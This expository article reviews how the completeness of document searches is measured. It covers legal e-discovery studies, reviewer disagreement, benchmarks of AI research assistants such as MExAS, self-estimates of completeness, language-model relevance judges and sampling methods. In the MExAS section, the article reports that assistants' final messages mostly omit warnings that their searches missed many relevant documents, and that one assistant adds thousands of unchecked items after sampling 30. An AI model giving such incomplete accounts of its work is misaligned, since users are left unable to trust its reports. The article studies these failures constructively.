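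The baseline used a fixed stopping rule instead of estimating its recall. It stopped once the number of irrelevant documents exceeded 1,000 plus half the number of relevant ones. With 400 relevant documents found, for example, it would stop after more than 1,200 irrelevant ones. Applied to an effective ranking, this rule missed about 5% of the relevant documents, while the two teams that relied on human judgment missed about 26%.

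Those teams were allowed to continue after the call, and both had reached 87% recall by the time they had submitted four documents for every relevant one in the collection, plus 1,000. They may have known that relevant documents remained and decided that finding them wasn't worth the extra reading. The documents they had missed at the call were also somewhat less important on average, as their recall of documents that the assessors had marked as "important" was 82% and 84% at that point.

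A call at 74% recall is thus a decision about effort, and we can't tell for certain from it how much the team believed it had found. Competent teams in the track, working on the same task, applied "reasonable" to results that covered anywhere from less than a quarter of the relevant documents to nearly all of them. The conditions were also unusually favorable, because each team received an authoritative judgment on every document it submitted. Grossman and colleagues found substantially lower recall when they measured it against a different assessor's judgments.

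### Users of web search and AI

Most people who search never assign probabilities or announce a stopping point, but simply look at the results and feel satisfied or not. In *The Relevance of Recall and Precision in User Evaluation* (1994), Louise Su studied searches that professionals ran for 40 people at universities, each with a real information need. Su compared the users' ratings of overall success with 20 other measures. Those ratings correlated with the users' satisfaction with how complete the results were, but not significantly with precision.

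People in this study evidently cared about completeness, and their judgment of the search was related to how complete they thought it was. But Su did not measure actual recall, so we can't tell from the study whether they were right. Satisfaction may follow perceived recall closely and still be a poor guide to actual recall, as it was for the STAIRS lawyers.

Searching the web can also make people think they know more. *Searching for Explanations* (Fisher, Goddu and Keil, 2015) reports nine experiments on this effect. In the basic design, one group looked up explanations online, such as how a zipper works, while another group answered without the internet. Both groups then rated how well they could answer questions on unrelated subjects, and those who had searched rated themselves higher. The effect persisted even when the researchers made the searches return no useful results.

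That last finding suggests that the act of searching can itself raise confidence, whatever the search finds. But participants rated their own knowledge, and nobody asked them what share of the available information they had found. A person could feel well informed about zippers while knowing that they hadn't read many of the pages on the subject.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Mark Steyvers and colleagues showed people a language model's answers to multiple-choice and short-answer questions, along with its explanations, and asked them to estimate how likely each answer was to be correct. Participants generally overestimated the model's accuracy, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. Their estimates improved when the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect the model's own confidence.

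Participants gave a numerical rating of their confidence in an answer, which the researchers could check, but a question with one correct option has no recall to estimate. An AI research assistant that lists 12 studies of a drug's side effects might describe all 12 correctly and miss 40 others, so a reader could be right to trust the descriptions even though the list is incomplete. A long, well-organized report would plausibly also make the list seem more complete, much as longer explanations made answers seem more accurate, but Steyvers and colleagues did not test this.

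No published experiment appears to have asked users of AI search what percentage of the relevant material they think an answer covers and then compared their estimates with measured recall. Such an experiment would be fairly simple on a collection whose relevant documents are already known. Researchers could give different groups reports based on 20%, 50% or 90% of those documents, keep the length and precision the same, and ask each reader to estimate the percentage covered. Similar estimates from the three groups would show that readers could not tell a thorough search from a poor one by its report. Varying the length while holding recall constant would show whether longer reports make a search seem more complete.

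## What AI research assistants miss and what they tell the user

In 2026 several teams measured how complete AI searches are. The most detailed results come from MExAS, the test tasks that Zhang and colleagues published in November. The three AI research assistants they tested found 63%, 70% and 82% of the relevant documents on average. The two with the lowest percentages hardly ever warned users that something might be missing.

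### Ten searches with known answers

MExAS consists of ten search tasks, each on a closed collection of 4,676 to 290,956 documents. In one task, the assistant must find every contract clause of a given type, such as clauses on revenue sharing. In another, it must find the passages of court opinions that cite a particular Supreme Court case, after the researchers have removed the case's name. The documents came from existing labeled datasets, so the researchers knew which ones were relevant. Relevant documents made up 3.7% to 8.4% of each collection.

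GPT-6.1-Sol and GPT-6-Astra ran in OpenAI's Codex, and Claude Opus 5.5 ran in Anthropic's Claude Code. Both are coding tools that let a model open files and write and run its own programs. Each assistant received a question and a folder of documents, and had no internet access. Each assistant did 100 searches in total, on ten random halves of each collection.

| | GPT-6.1-Sol | GPT-6-Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
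|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 62.8% | 69.6% | 81.9% |
| Precision | 64.9% | 65.0% | 60.9% |
| Recall when handed 100 documents to judge | 93.2% | 93.0% | 93.4% |
| Final messages that mention possible gaps | 6 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 72 of 100 |
| Cost of one search for each of the ten tasks | $36 | $173 | $317 |

The third row comes from a separate test of whether the assistants could recognize a relevant document when given one. For each task, Zhang and colleagues gave them 100 documents, half of them relevant. All three assistants had an F1 of about 93% or more, compared with 56% to 64% in the full searches.

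Part of that gap arises because precision depends on how common relevant documents are. Suppose an assistant flags 93% of relevant documents and 7% of irrelevant ones. If half of the documents are relevant, its precision is 93%. If only 5% are relevant, its precision drops to 41%, because there are far more irrelevant documents to flag by mistake. Recall doesn't have this dependence, so it is the fairer comparison, but it still fell from 93% to between 63% and 82%.

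The labels contain errors too. The researchers had another model review 1,000 documents that the assistants had returned but that were labeled irrelevant. It judged the label wrong in 58.5% of cases, so true precision was probably higher than the table shows. The researchers don't describe a similar review of the missed documents, so the recall figures could be off in either direction.

An assistant's average recall on a benchmark is a weak guide to any single search, because recall varies widely between tasks and can vary widely within one. GPT-6.1-Sol found 95.5% of the clinical notes that contained a medical error, in collections of about 2,300 short notes. In collections of about 145,000 statements, it found 20.3% of those contradicted by an accompanying passage, which matches the lawyers' recall in STAIRS. When it searched ten random halves of one collection of computer programs for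 faulty ones, its recall ranged from 22.6% to 77.4%.

### Searching with filter rules

The two Codex assistants searched mainly by writing filter rules. They read a small sample of documents, wrote a program to pick out documents with certain features, ran it over the collection, looked at some of the matches and revised the rules.

To find contradicted statements in the full collection of 290,956, GPT-6.1-Sol first printed 295 of the statements with their passages and wrote rules to detect conflicting negations, numbers, actions and dates. After several revisions, it returned 3,260 statements, of which 2,057 were in fact contradicted, a precision of 63%. The collection held 11,638 contradicted statements, so recall was 18%.

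Like the keyword queries in STAIRS, filter rules find only the kinds of relevant document that the searcher foresaw. In a search for false claims, GPT-6-Astra picked out claims containing words that did not appear in the evidence. This rule missed a claim that swapped two reviewers' ratings, because both ratings appeared in the evidence. In a search for programs that an online judge had rejected, GPT-6.1-Sol ran each program on the sample tests printed with the problem and looked mainly at the failures. But 221 of the 305 rejected programs passed every sample test and failed only on hidden ones, and GPT-6.1-Sol missed 197 of these.

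To measure how much of each document an assistant had read, the researchers listed every five-word sequence that occurred in that document and no other. They then counted how many of these sequences appeared in the recorded output of the assistant's tools, for example when it printed a file. They ignored text the assistant had written itself. If 10 of a document's 40 sequences appeared, its exposure was 25%. The researchers called a document "never shown" at 0%, "partly shown" above 0% but below 50%, and "mostly shown" from 50% up. They note that the method may somewhat overestimate reading.

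In GPT-6.1-Sol's search for contradictions, 98.9% of the documents were "never shown". On three of the ten tasks, 84% to 98% of the relevant documents that the Codex assistants missed were also "never shown". When a relevant document was "mostly shown", the assistants returned it 91% of the time. They might not reach 91% recall by reading everything, though, because they had chosen which documents to print, and those were presumably easier to recognize as relevant.

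Recall fell as the collections grew. GPT-6-Astra's average recall was 84.3% on a tenth of each collection, 77.6% on a quarter, 70.9% on half, 63.1% on three quarters and 53.1% on the whole. The assistants did not read more to compensate. In the search for contradictions, 4,510 documents were "mostly shown" to GPT-6.1-Sol when it searched a quarter of the collection, but only 1,338 when it searched all of it.

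GPT-6-Astra's recall dropped by 24 points from the quarter-size collections to the full ones, but its precision stayed between 62% and 65%. A user who checked the returned documents would have seen about the same quality in both. Someone who tests an assistant on a small part of a collection before letting it search the rest may therefore greatly overestimate how much of the relevant material it will find.

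### Splitting the reading among sub-agents

In 99 of its 100 runs, Claude Opus 5.5 divided the work among sub-agents, which are separate model sessions that each receive a portion of the documents. The median run used 56.5 sub-agents. To save money, the researchers limited the sub-agents to a smaller model, Claude Haiku 5.5. Average recall with this strategy fell only slightly as the collection grew, from 84.2% on a tenth of the documents to 81.2% on all of them.

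Opus 5.5 split the full set of 290,956 statements into 179 portions and had sub-agents label every statement. Its recall was 79.7%, compared with 18% for GPT-6.1-Sol. Opus 5.5 still missed 2,359 contradictions, and 2,345 of these were "mostly shown", so the sub-agents had received the text and misjudged it. Evidence that an assistant opened every document can't rule out such misses.

The sub-agents had marked 5,161 statements as possible contradictions. Opus 5.5 looked at 30 of them, judged about 23 to be real and added all 5,161 to its answer. According to the labels, only 26% were real. Recall rose from 68.0% to 79.7%, but precision fell from 67.5% to 54.9%. A random sample of 30 would almost never contain 23 real contradictions if the true share were 26%, so either Opus 5.5 was too lenient or many of the labels were wrong.

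The main model, Opus 5.5, wrote the final message but received little of the text. Over the 100 runs, 79% of documents were "mostly shown" to the sub-agents and about 1% to the main model. On some tasks even the sub-agents received only fragments. To find papers that report a given drug reaction, Opus 5.5 filtered the collection by keyword and then sent the sub-agents excerpts of the matching papers. In one such run it missed 232 answers. Of these, 196 passed the keyword filter, but a sub-agent scored them too low.

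The researchers also tried a much simpler method. They gave every document, in batches of up to 20, to a cheap model called GPT-6-Luna and asked which ones were relevant. Recall was 80.8%, almost the same as for Opus 5.5, and the ten tasks cost $29 (about a hundredth of a cent per document) instead of $317.

The cheap method's precision was only 43.5%, so more than half of the documents it returned were labeled irrelevant. The researchers suggest having a stronger model recheck those documents, which should still cost far less than using Opus 5.5 on everything. They tested the cheap method on one half of each collection rather than ten, and it did not beat Opus 5.5 on every task. Its recall was higher than Opus 5.5's average on court decisions that incorrectly summarize a cited case (56% versus 34%) but lower on faulty programs (79% versus 96%). For collections of this size, though, cost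 is no longer a good reason to leave most documents unread.

### Warnings in the final message

Zhang and colleagues also checked the final message of each of the 300 runs. In 184 of the 200 Codex runs, the message didn't mention that the search might be incomplete. Of the other 16 runs, 14 were searches for contradictions. One of those messages included the statement that "only 6,150 of 145,478 records were individually reviewed", which is the kind of information a user needs. The final message mentioned possible gaps in 72 of the 100 Opus 5.5 runs, and only a limitation of the method, such as keyword filtering, in another 27.

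The assistant that gave the most warnings had the highest recall, and the one that gave the fewest had the lowest. A user who took the lack of a warning as a good sign would have trusted the assistant that missed the most. With three assistants, two of them running in the same tool, it's impossible to tell whether the difference comes from the models or the software around them. The counts also don't show whether Opus 5.5 gave its warnings in the runs where it missed the most.

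A general warning is of limited use. After the search for contradictions with 18% recall, GPT-6.1-Sol described its classifications as "heuristic" and "partly unverified". A user would be unlikely to infer from those words that four-fifths of the answers were missing. After a search for rejected programs, Opus 5.5 reported 501 and added that the true number was probably somewhat higher. According to the labels, there were 305, and Opus had found 294 of them, so its search was nearly complete and its much larger error was to include 207 programs that didn't belong.

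### Asking a model how complete its search is

A percentage would be more useful than a general warning. *SeekerGym* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could give one. Its models, which included GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, were older and mostly smaller than those in MExAS, so the scores are weak evidence about current assistants.

The test treats a long article as a complete account of its topic. The researchers split 120 Wikipedia articles into about 46 passages each, and 80 surveys of machine learning research into about 103 each. A model received the topic and the article's abstract and could make up to 100 queries. Each query returned every passage that scored high enough on a numerical measure of how similar its meaning was to the query. Completeness is the share of the article's passages that the model retrieved, which is recall with the article as the collection.

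The best average was 42.5% on Wikipedia and 29.2% on the surveys. These figures depend on how close a match the researchers required. For example, a query about a Maserati's acceleration and weight retrieved one passage at the chosen threshold and would have retrieved none at a slightly stricter one. When the researchers gave the models an outline of the article with the missing passages marked, which a real searcher would not have, one model's average on Wikipedia rose from 41.0% to 57.6%.

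To test the self-estimates, the researchers gave each model random subsets of an article's passages, rather than the results of its own searches, so that they knew the true percentage. They then asked the model what share of the article it had been given. All six models tended to estimate too high when the true share was close to zero. Some of this is unavoidable, since an estimate can't be below zero, but Gemini 2.0 Flash often answered nearly 100% when it had very little of the article. Qwen3-235B tended to estimate too high in the middle of the range, though it recognized nearly complete sets. GPT-4o-mini estimated too low for nearly complete sets, rarely giving a figure near 100%. The two GPT-oss models were the most accurate. The other four models' estimates were less accurate than giving the average completeness every time.

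Kim and colleagues then used conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns an estimate into a range with a known error rate. It works as follows:

1. Collect n cases where the true completeness is known, and record the size of the model's error in each.
2. Sort the errors from smallest to largest and take the one at position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up. Call it q. With the 297 Wikipedia cases, q is the 269th smallest error.
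3. Report each new estimate as a range, from the estimate minus q to the estimate plus q. At least 90% of such ranges should contain the true value.

The ranges were very wide. For GPT-oss-120b, the most accurate model, q was 0.38 on Wikipedia, so an estimate of 60% becomes a range from 22% to 98%. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, q was 0.74, and the same estimate becomes 0% to 100%. The researchers propose that a search could end once the bottom of the range reaches the user's target. But even if GPT-oss-120b's estimate is 100%, the bottom of the range is only 62%, so the search would never end for a user who needs 80%.

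The 90% figure assumes exchangeability, which roughly means that the new case arises in the same way as the known ones, so its error is no more likely than any of theirs to be among the largest. The random subsets of passages used in the test meet this condition, but a real search finds the easy passages first, and what it finds later depends on what it found before. The researchers acknowledge that nobody knows whether the calibration carries over to real searches. The 90% is also an average over all cases, so the rate could be lower among the searches with the highest estimates.

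### Searching the open web

Nobody can label every page on the web, so researchers write questions whose complete answers they can establish in other ways. *DeepSearchQA* (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) used 900 such questions. One asks for all countries with 1 to 2 million people, a life expectancy of at least 75 and a measles immunization rate of at least 85%, according to World Bank data for 2023.

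The best system in the January 2026 paper, Google's Gemini Deep Research Agent, answered 66% of the questions exactly right and 10% entirely wrong. On another 10% it found every correct item but added wrong ones, and on the remaining 14% or so it found only part of the answer. GPT-5 Pro's results were similar. Gupta and colleagues describe two opposite failures, stopping too early and padding the list with doubtful items to be safe. Both kinds of list can look like careful work, so someone who sees only the list may not be able to tell which failure has happened.

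Current systems are newer, and few real research questions have such short, definite answers. *DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, October 2026) gave agents broad research topics and scored their reports against hidden checklists of about 300 items per topic, drawn from Wikipedia. Claude Opus 5 had the highest coverage score, at 57%. This score measures what reached the reader rather than what the search found, because a report can leave out a fact that the agent found.

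The completeness of a literature search can be checked against the papers that experts cite. *TaxoBench* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) gave seven research agents the topics of 72 highly cited surveys about language models and checked how many of the surveys' 3,815 cited papers they found. The best agent, OpenAI's o3, found 20.9% and the worst 3.2%. In a later test of three current agents, the best found 25.1%, and the gains came mainly from listing more papers.

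A citation list is an imperfect answer key, so these figures may not be as bad as they look. Authors leave out relevant papers because they don't know of them or have cited enough already, and they cite some papers only in passing. *ScholarCatalyst* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from SeekerGym's, shows how many relevant papers a list can omit. For 207 computer science papers, the lead authors looked at candidate papers and marked those that had helped their project or could have. For questions about a particular subfield, 43.6% of the papers they marked were not in their own bibliography, but for the project's central question the figure was only 4.5%.

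Suppose a survey cites 50 papers and an agent lists 36, including 10 of those 50, so its measured recall is 20%. If there are 40 equally relevant papers that the survey doesn't cite, the agent's true recall is 26/90, or 29%, if it listed 16 of them, and 10/90, or 11%, if it listed none. TaxoBench scores are therefore more useful for comparing agents than for measuring recall. The task is still hard when relevance is based on the authors' own judgments. In ScholarCatalyst, an agent built on Claude Fable 5.1 had only 51% of the papers the authors marked in its top 20 results, even though the model might have seen the finished projects in training.

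### Tools that cut off their results

Some gaps arise before the model has any results to judge, because databases and search tools often return results a page at a time or stop at a fixed maximum. In *Reliable Agentic Data Systems*, Xiaofei Zhang (2026) describes an agent that queries a database for the number of accounts connected to a certain account in March. The database returns its default page of 100 rows, with a total count of 343.

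With that total, the agent can correctly answer "343" and can tell that it hasn't seen 243 of the rows. If 12 of the 100 rows it received are from Ohio, the total from Ohio is between 12 and 255. If none are, the agent still can't conclude that there are no Ohio accounts. Without the total, it can establish only that there are at least 100 accounts, and an answer of "100" would look normal to both the agent and the user.

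In Zhang's hypothetical example, a database returns 100 rows without reporting whether there are more. Zhang points out that a more capable model wouldn't solve this problem, because no model can reconstruct information the database never reported. Asking the model whether it found everything won't help either, because the 100 rows look the same whether or not there are more. The paper doesn't estimate how often such cutoffs mislead real agents.

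Reporting the cutoff may not be enough either. In one of the MExAS searches for drug reactions, a sub-agent received an excerpt from a paper about a patient with COVID-19 and a low platelet count. The excerpt included a note that 18 sentences matched and only the first 7 were shown. A sentence outside the excerpt discussed whether a drug might have caused the low platelet count, which made the paper relevant. The sub-agent could have opened the full paper but didn't, and scored it 0.15 out of 1. Zhang proposes that, before an answer goes out, software compare the agent's claims with the database's record of what it delivered. Such a check would stop the agent from reporting that no account was in Ohio while 243 rows remained unread.

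## Choosing who judges relevance, and allowing for their mistakes

Every recall figure depends on someone's decisions about which documents are relevant. The person who asked for the search is the natural judge, but they seldom have time to read thousands of documents, and in a lawsuit the other side usually won't show them the null set. So other people do most of the judging, and even trained reviewers often disagree about the same documents.

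### How often reviewers agree

One measure of agreement is overlap, the number of documents that both reviewers mark as relevant divided by the number that at least one of them marks. If two reviewers each mark 100 documents and have 60 of them in common, their overlap is 60/140, or 43%.

Ellen Voorhees of NIST compared the judgments of three assessors on each of 49 TREC topics. Overlap between pairs of assessors ranged from 42% to 49%, as Grossman and Cormack (2011) report in *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient*. The first assessor had written the topic, so it is reasonable to treat that assessor's decisions as correct. By that standard, the other two recognized only 53% and 62% of the relevant documents, although they were shown all of them.

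Disagreement between assessors matters little to researchers who only want to know which of several systems is best. Voorhees (1998) found that the ranking of systems stayed much the same whichever set of judgments she used. But the recall of a single search can change a great deal depending on the assessor.

Legal reviewers are no more consistent. *Document Categorization in Legal Electronic Discovery* (Roitblat, Kershaw and Oot, 2010) describes two checks from TREC's Legal Track. In 2006, second assessors agreed with the first on about 76% of documents in samples split evenly between relevant and irrelevant documents. In 2008, new assessors marked as relevant only 58% of the documents previously judged relevant, along with 18% of those previously judged irrelevant.

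Roitblat and colleagues then ran a larger test with documents that the telephone company Verizon had reviewed for the US Justice Department. The original review had employed 225 lawyers and cost $13.6 million. About two years later, two teams of five experienced reviewers judged a random sample of 5,000 of the documents without knowing the original decisions. Team A agreed with the original review on 76% of them and Team B on 72%. The original lawyers had marked only 9.8% of the sample as relevant, so a reviewer who rejected every document would have agreed with them on 90% of the sample, more than either team did.

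Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance. The two teams agreed on 70.3% of documents, but given how many each marked as relevant, we would expect them to agree on 61.0% by chance. Kappa is (70.3 − 61.0) / (100 − 61.0), or 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement.

Oot, a senior Verizon litigator who co-wrote the study, then settled the teams' 1,487 disagreements. Each team's recall depends heavily on whether his decisions or those of the original review count as correct.

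| | Recall against the adjudicated decisions | Recall against the original review |
|---|---|---|
| Team A | 77% | 49% |
| Team B | 84% | 54% |

The adjudicated standard favors the two teams because it accepts every decision they agreed on. Even so, if the standard is correct, the original review found only 216 of the 955 relevant documents in the sample, a recall of 23%. The original reviewers read every document but apparently did little better than the keyword searches in STAIRS.

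Researchers dispute why reviewers disagree. Grossman and Cormack examined 211 relevant documents that professional reviewers had missed on two TREC topics. They classified 65% of the misses as plain errors, such as rejecting an e-mail about fantasy football dues when the request covered fantasy football. Another 31% came from misinterpreting the request, and only 4% were arguable. According to e-Discovery Team, other researchers think relevance is inherently fuzzy. The choice of documents probably favored the error explanation, because a senior lawyer had already ruled each one relevant, and Grossman and Cormack knew this when they classified them.

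The same two researchers later helped run a review that suggests interpretation plays a larger role. In *Factors Affecting the Performance of Reviewers in a Large-Scale Technology-Assisted Review Project*, Harbison, Grossman and colleagues observed barristers reviewing the files of a defunct Irish insurer. Pairs of barristers agreed with each other between 56% and 97% of the time. On one category of documents, one pair agreed 89% of the time and another only 56%, even though the second pair had the same briefing and discussed what should count as relevant. On a four-level scale from "strongly agree" to "not relevant", one pair differed by two or more levels on a fifth of the documents.

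The cause matters because a second reading can catch careless mistakes, but it can't settle what an ambiguous request means. Someone with authority over the request has to decide that, preferably before the judging starts.

### Software against exhaustive manual review

Lawyers have often treated reading every document as the standard a search should meet. Grossman and Cormack tested this idea with data from TREC's 2009 Legal Track, in which teams searched 836,165 Enron e-mails and attachments. They compared five technology-assisted reviews, four by the University of Waterloo and one by the legal search company H5, with reviews by TREC's human reviewers. Law students reviewed the first two topics in the table, and professional reviewers did the other three.

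| Topic | Recall, assisted | Recall, manual | Precision, assisted | Precision, manual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepay transactions | 77.8% | 75.6% | 91.2% | 5.0% |
| Transactions under an accounting rule | 67.3% | 79.9% | 88.4% | 26.7% |
| Financial forecasts | 86.5% | 25.2% | 69.2% | 12.5% |
| Document destruction | 76.2% | 36.9% | 84.4% | 25.5% |
| Football and gambling | 76.1% | 79.0% | 90.7% | 89.0% |
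| Average | 76.7% | 59.3% | 84.7% | 31.7% |

The assisted teams read only 1.9% of the collection on average. Their advantage in precision was highly significant, but the difference in average recall was not. On three topics the two methods' recall was statistically indistinguishable, and on the other two the professional reviewers missed most of the relevant documents. The results are good evidence that assisted review can match the recall of manual review with much less reading, but weaker evidence that it usually finds more.

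Grossman and Cormack chose these two of the eleven teams because they expected them to make the best case for assisted review. The significant results remained significant after a statistical correction for this choice, which addresses the possibility that the choice was lucky. But these were two of the best teams, so the comparison doesn't show how well a typical vendor would do.

The human reviewers judged only a sample of about 7,000 documents per topic, and Grossman and Cormack estimated how they would have judged the rest. On prepay transactions, the published figures imply that the law students wrongly marked only about 4% of irrelevant documents as relevant. Their precision was still just 5%, because that 4% came to about 36,000 false alarms in a collection with roughly 2,500 relevant documents.

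The answer key is open to criticism too. A reviewer's decision stood unless a team appealed to a senior lawyer. Teams had no reason to appeal decisions they agreed with, so the process could correct a reviewer's mistake that hurt a team but leave one that the team had also made. Cormack had also taken part in Waterloo's reviews. He and Grossman point out that some errors favored the manual reviewers, since any of their mistakes that the teams didn't appeal counted as correct. Those reviewers also had more detailed guidance than the teams.

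### What a reviewer's mistakes do to recall

False alarms cause the same trouble when someone samples a null set to find out what a search missed. Let e be the true elusion. A reviewer's sensitivity is the share of relevant documents that the reviewer marks as relevant, and specificity is the share of irrelevant documents that the reviewer marks as irrelevant. On average, the reviewer will report

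apparent elusion = e × sensitivity + (1 − e) × (1 − specificity).

The first term counts relevant documents that the reviewer recognizes, and the second counts false alarms. With a true elusion of 0.4%, a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99%, the reviewer reports an elusion of 0.004 × 0.80 + 0.996 × 0.01 = 0.0132, or about 1.3%, which is more than three times the true value.

Suppose the search found 1,600 relevant documents and left out 100,000 others, of which 400 are relevant. True recall is 80%. The table shows the estimates different reviewers would produce on average, if the count of 1,600 is correct.

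| Reviewer of the null set | Sensitivity | Specificity | Apparent elusion | Estimated recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 100% | 100% | 0.40% | 80% |
| Makes ordinary mistakes | 80% | 99% | 1.32% | 55% |
| Shares the search's blind spots | 20% | 99.9% | 0.18% | 90% |
| Shares the blind spots, no false alarms | 20% | 100% | 0.08% | 95% |

The last two reviewers make the search look better than it was. This can happen when the person who trained the software also checks its null set. If that person wrongly believed that messages calling an accident an "unfortunate situation" were irrelevant, the software would have learned to leave them out, and the same person would reject them again in the sample. The reviewer's sensitivity might be excellent for relevant documents in general but poor for the ones the search missed, so a test on ordinary documents wouldn't reveal the problem.

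When relevant documents are rare, a reviewer's false alarms can easily outnumber the relevant documents they miss. If the reviewer recognizes 80% of relevant documents, and 0.4% of the documents the search left out are relevant (the elusion rate), the two kinds of mistake cancel out only when the reviewer wrongly marks about one irrelevant document in 1,250 as relevant. A higher rate of false alarms makes the search look less complete than it was.

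An overseer could in principle correct the estimate by solving the formula for e:

e = (apparent elusion + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

This correction works only if specificity is known very precisely. For the reviewer who reported 1.32%, assuming a specificity of 98.7% instead of 99% gives a corrected elusion of 0.02% and an estimated recall of 99%. Assuming 99.5% gives a corrected elusion of 1.03% and an estimated recall of 61%.

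A safer approach is to have a second, more authoritative reviewer reread the documents marked as relevant, since there are usually few of them. In a sample of 3,000 documents from this null set, the ordinary reviewer would mark about 40 as relevant, of which 30 would be false alarms. Removing those lowers apparent elusion to 0.32% and brings estimated recall to 83%, close to the true 80%. The remaining error comes from relevant documents that the first reviewer rejected. To detect those, the second reviewer also needs to read some of the rejected documents, mixed in with the others and without seeing the first reviewer's decisions.

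### Blind and independent review

A reviewer who knows a sample comes from the null set also knows that each document they mark as relevant will lower the search's reported recall. Harbison and colleagues concluded that this incentive makes reviewers, consciously or not, apply a stricter standard to the null set than they did in the main review. This inflates the reported recall by undercounting the relevant documents that the search missed.

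They checked a commercial review tool in two ways. In an elusion test, reviewers judged a sample of the null set. The second test estimated recall from a sample of the tool's results, a rival's results and documents nobody had reviewed. Across the six categories that had both tests, average recall was 70% in the original reviewers' elusion tests but 57% in the second test. When a different pair of reviewers did the elusion tests, the average was almost the same, at 69%, but results for individual categories varied widely. In a category that had only elusion tests, recall was 89% according to the original reviewers and 15% according to the new pair. For a vaguely defined category, the figures were 98% and 100%, because reviewers could justify rejecting almost everything.

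The rival tool was Grossman and Cormack's own, so they had an interest in the commercial tool's lower score. But that interest can't explain why the two elusion tests disagreed, and the disagreement shows that a new reviewer is not enough. The reviewer also needs to be blind, which means not knowing whether the search returned a document or how anyone coded it before. An overseer can arrange this by shuffling the null-set sample together with documents the search returned and removing anything that reveals their origin.

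Cormack, Grossman and colleagues (2024), in *Unbiased Validation of Technology-Assisted Review for eDiscovery*, use blind judgments to compare a search with having people read everything. They object that in most lawsuits the same decisions train the software, determine when the review stops and then validate it. Both of their designs embed blind judgments in the review itself and use them to estimate what exhaustive manual review would have found, so that the search and the manual review are measured by the same test.

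A simplified example shows why such a comparison is useful. Suppose a random sample of the collection goes into the reviewers' normal batches without a label, and two reviewers judge each sampled document separately. The second reviewer marks 100 as relevant, and the first marks 70 of those. Having the first reviewer read the whole collection would then give 70% recall, measured by the second reviewer's judgments. If the assisted review found 66 of the 100, its recall would be only four points lower than reading everything. If the first reviewer had marked 90 of the 100, the gap would be 24 points, which is a large loss.

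This is a fairer test for software, but a favorable result shows only that the search did about as well as people would have. If both reviewers misunderstood the request in the same way, the assisted review and the manual review would both look better than they were.

### Language models as judges

A language model can judge a large sample cheaply and without tiring. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (Balog, Metzler and Qin, 2025) cites research in which larger models agreed with people on yes-or-no relevance about as well as people agreed with one another. The paper's own experiments found the models more lenient than human judges.

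A lenient judge inflates the estimate of elusion in a null set. Suppose a model recognizes 93% of relevant documents and wrongly marks 7% of irrelevant ones as relevant, in line with the MExAS assistants' scores when given 100 documents to judge. If the true elusion is 0.4%, the model's judgments would put it at 7.3%. The model's false-alarm rate might be lower on a null set, because many of the documents have nothing to do with the request, but an overseer would have to measure that.

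Model judgments have mostly been useful for ranking systems, which is the more forgiving task. *NormasTCU* (2026) tested them on a Brazilian Portuguese collection and found them usable for measures that reward placing relevant documents near the top, but inadequate for comparing systems by precision or recall in the first ten results. The evidence on recall is mixed. *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* (2026) cites a large comparison in which model and reference judgments ranked systems similarly by recall in the first 100 results but agreed less on individual topics, and an overseer with one search has only one topic.

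The judge may also be related to the searcher. Meng, Mo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* with eight re-rankers, models that reorder search results by how relevant they seem. Each re-ranker judged the rankings produced by all eight and by a plain keyword search. The judges tended to score their own rankings highest, followed by those of models from the same family. For example, the judge based on RankLLaMA-7B put RankLLaMA-7B first and the larger RankLLaMA-13B second, while the judge based on RankLLaMA-13B reversed the order. Balog and colleagues also found that language-model judges significantly favored rankings by language models.

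These experiments scored rankings, often with models older than today's assistants, and did not estimate recall from a null set. In such an estimate, a related judge would probably reject the same relevant documents as the searcher. In the MExAS search for contradictions, Claude Opus 5.5 and its Claude Haiku 5.5 sub-agents found 9,279 statements and missed 2,359, mostly because the sub-agents misjudged them. If Haiku then checked the null set, wrongly rejected nine in ten of the missed statements and accepted nothing irrelevant, it would find about 236 of them. Estimated recall would be 98%, although true recall was 80%.

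Using a model from another company reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, since different models can misjudge the same documents. Balog and colleagues describe a more dependable arrangement at Microsoft Bing, where trained human assessors regularly check the model's relevance labels. For a null set, those checks need to include documents the model rejected, because checking only the documents it marked as relevant can't reveal the ones it missed.

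## Estimating recall from a random sample

An overseer can estimate how many relevant documents a search missed by having a judge read a random sample. The estimate is valid only if the judge makes very few mistakes and the overseer runs the test once, after the search has ended. Lewis and colleagues show that people who keep testing and stop at the first good result have lower recall, on average, than they report.

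Suppose a search of 100,000 documents returned 5,000, of which 4,000 are relevant. The overseer can sample the whole collection, sample only the 95,000 documents left out (the null set), or take separate samples from the documents that the search accepted, rejected and never reached.

### Sampling the whole collection

The most direct method is to draw documents at random from the whole collection, judge each one for relevance, and check which of the relevant ones the search found. If the sample contains y relevant documents and the search found x of them, estimated recall is x/y. For example, if a sample of 1,500 from this collection contained 66 relevant documents and the search had found 60 of them, estimated recall would be 60/66, or 91%.

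A different sample could have given a different figure, so the estimate needs a confidence interval. A 95% interval comes from a procedure that would capture the true value in at least 95% of repeated samples. The usual "exact" method, called Clopper-Pearson, sets the lower end at the recall for which 60 or more of the 66 would turn up only 2.5% of the time, and the upper end at the recall for which 60 or fewer would turn up equally rarely. Here the interval runs from 81% to 97%.

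Its width depends on the 66 relevant documents in the sample far more than on the 1,500 that someone had to read. Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, point out that lawyers often get this wrong. A popular rule holds that 385 documents are enough to estimate recall to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence. The number comes from the formula

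1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.05² = 384.2,

where 1.96 is the multiplier for 95% confidence, 0.05 is the margin, and 0.5 is the proportion that needs the largest sample. For recall, all 385 documents have to be relevant ones. If 10% of the collection is relevant, that takes a sample of about 3,850. At a prevalence of 2% it takes 19,250, and at 0.5% it takes 77,000. If recall is near 90%, about 140 relevant documents would do, but the overseer can't count on that before the test.

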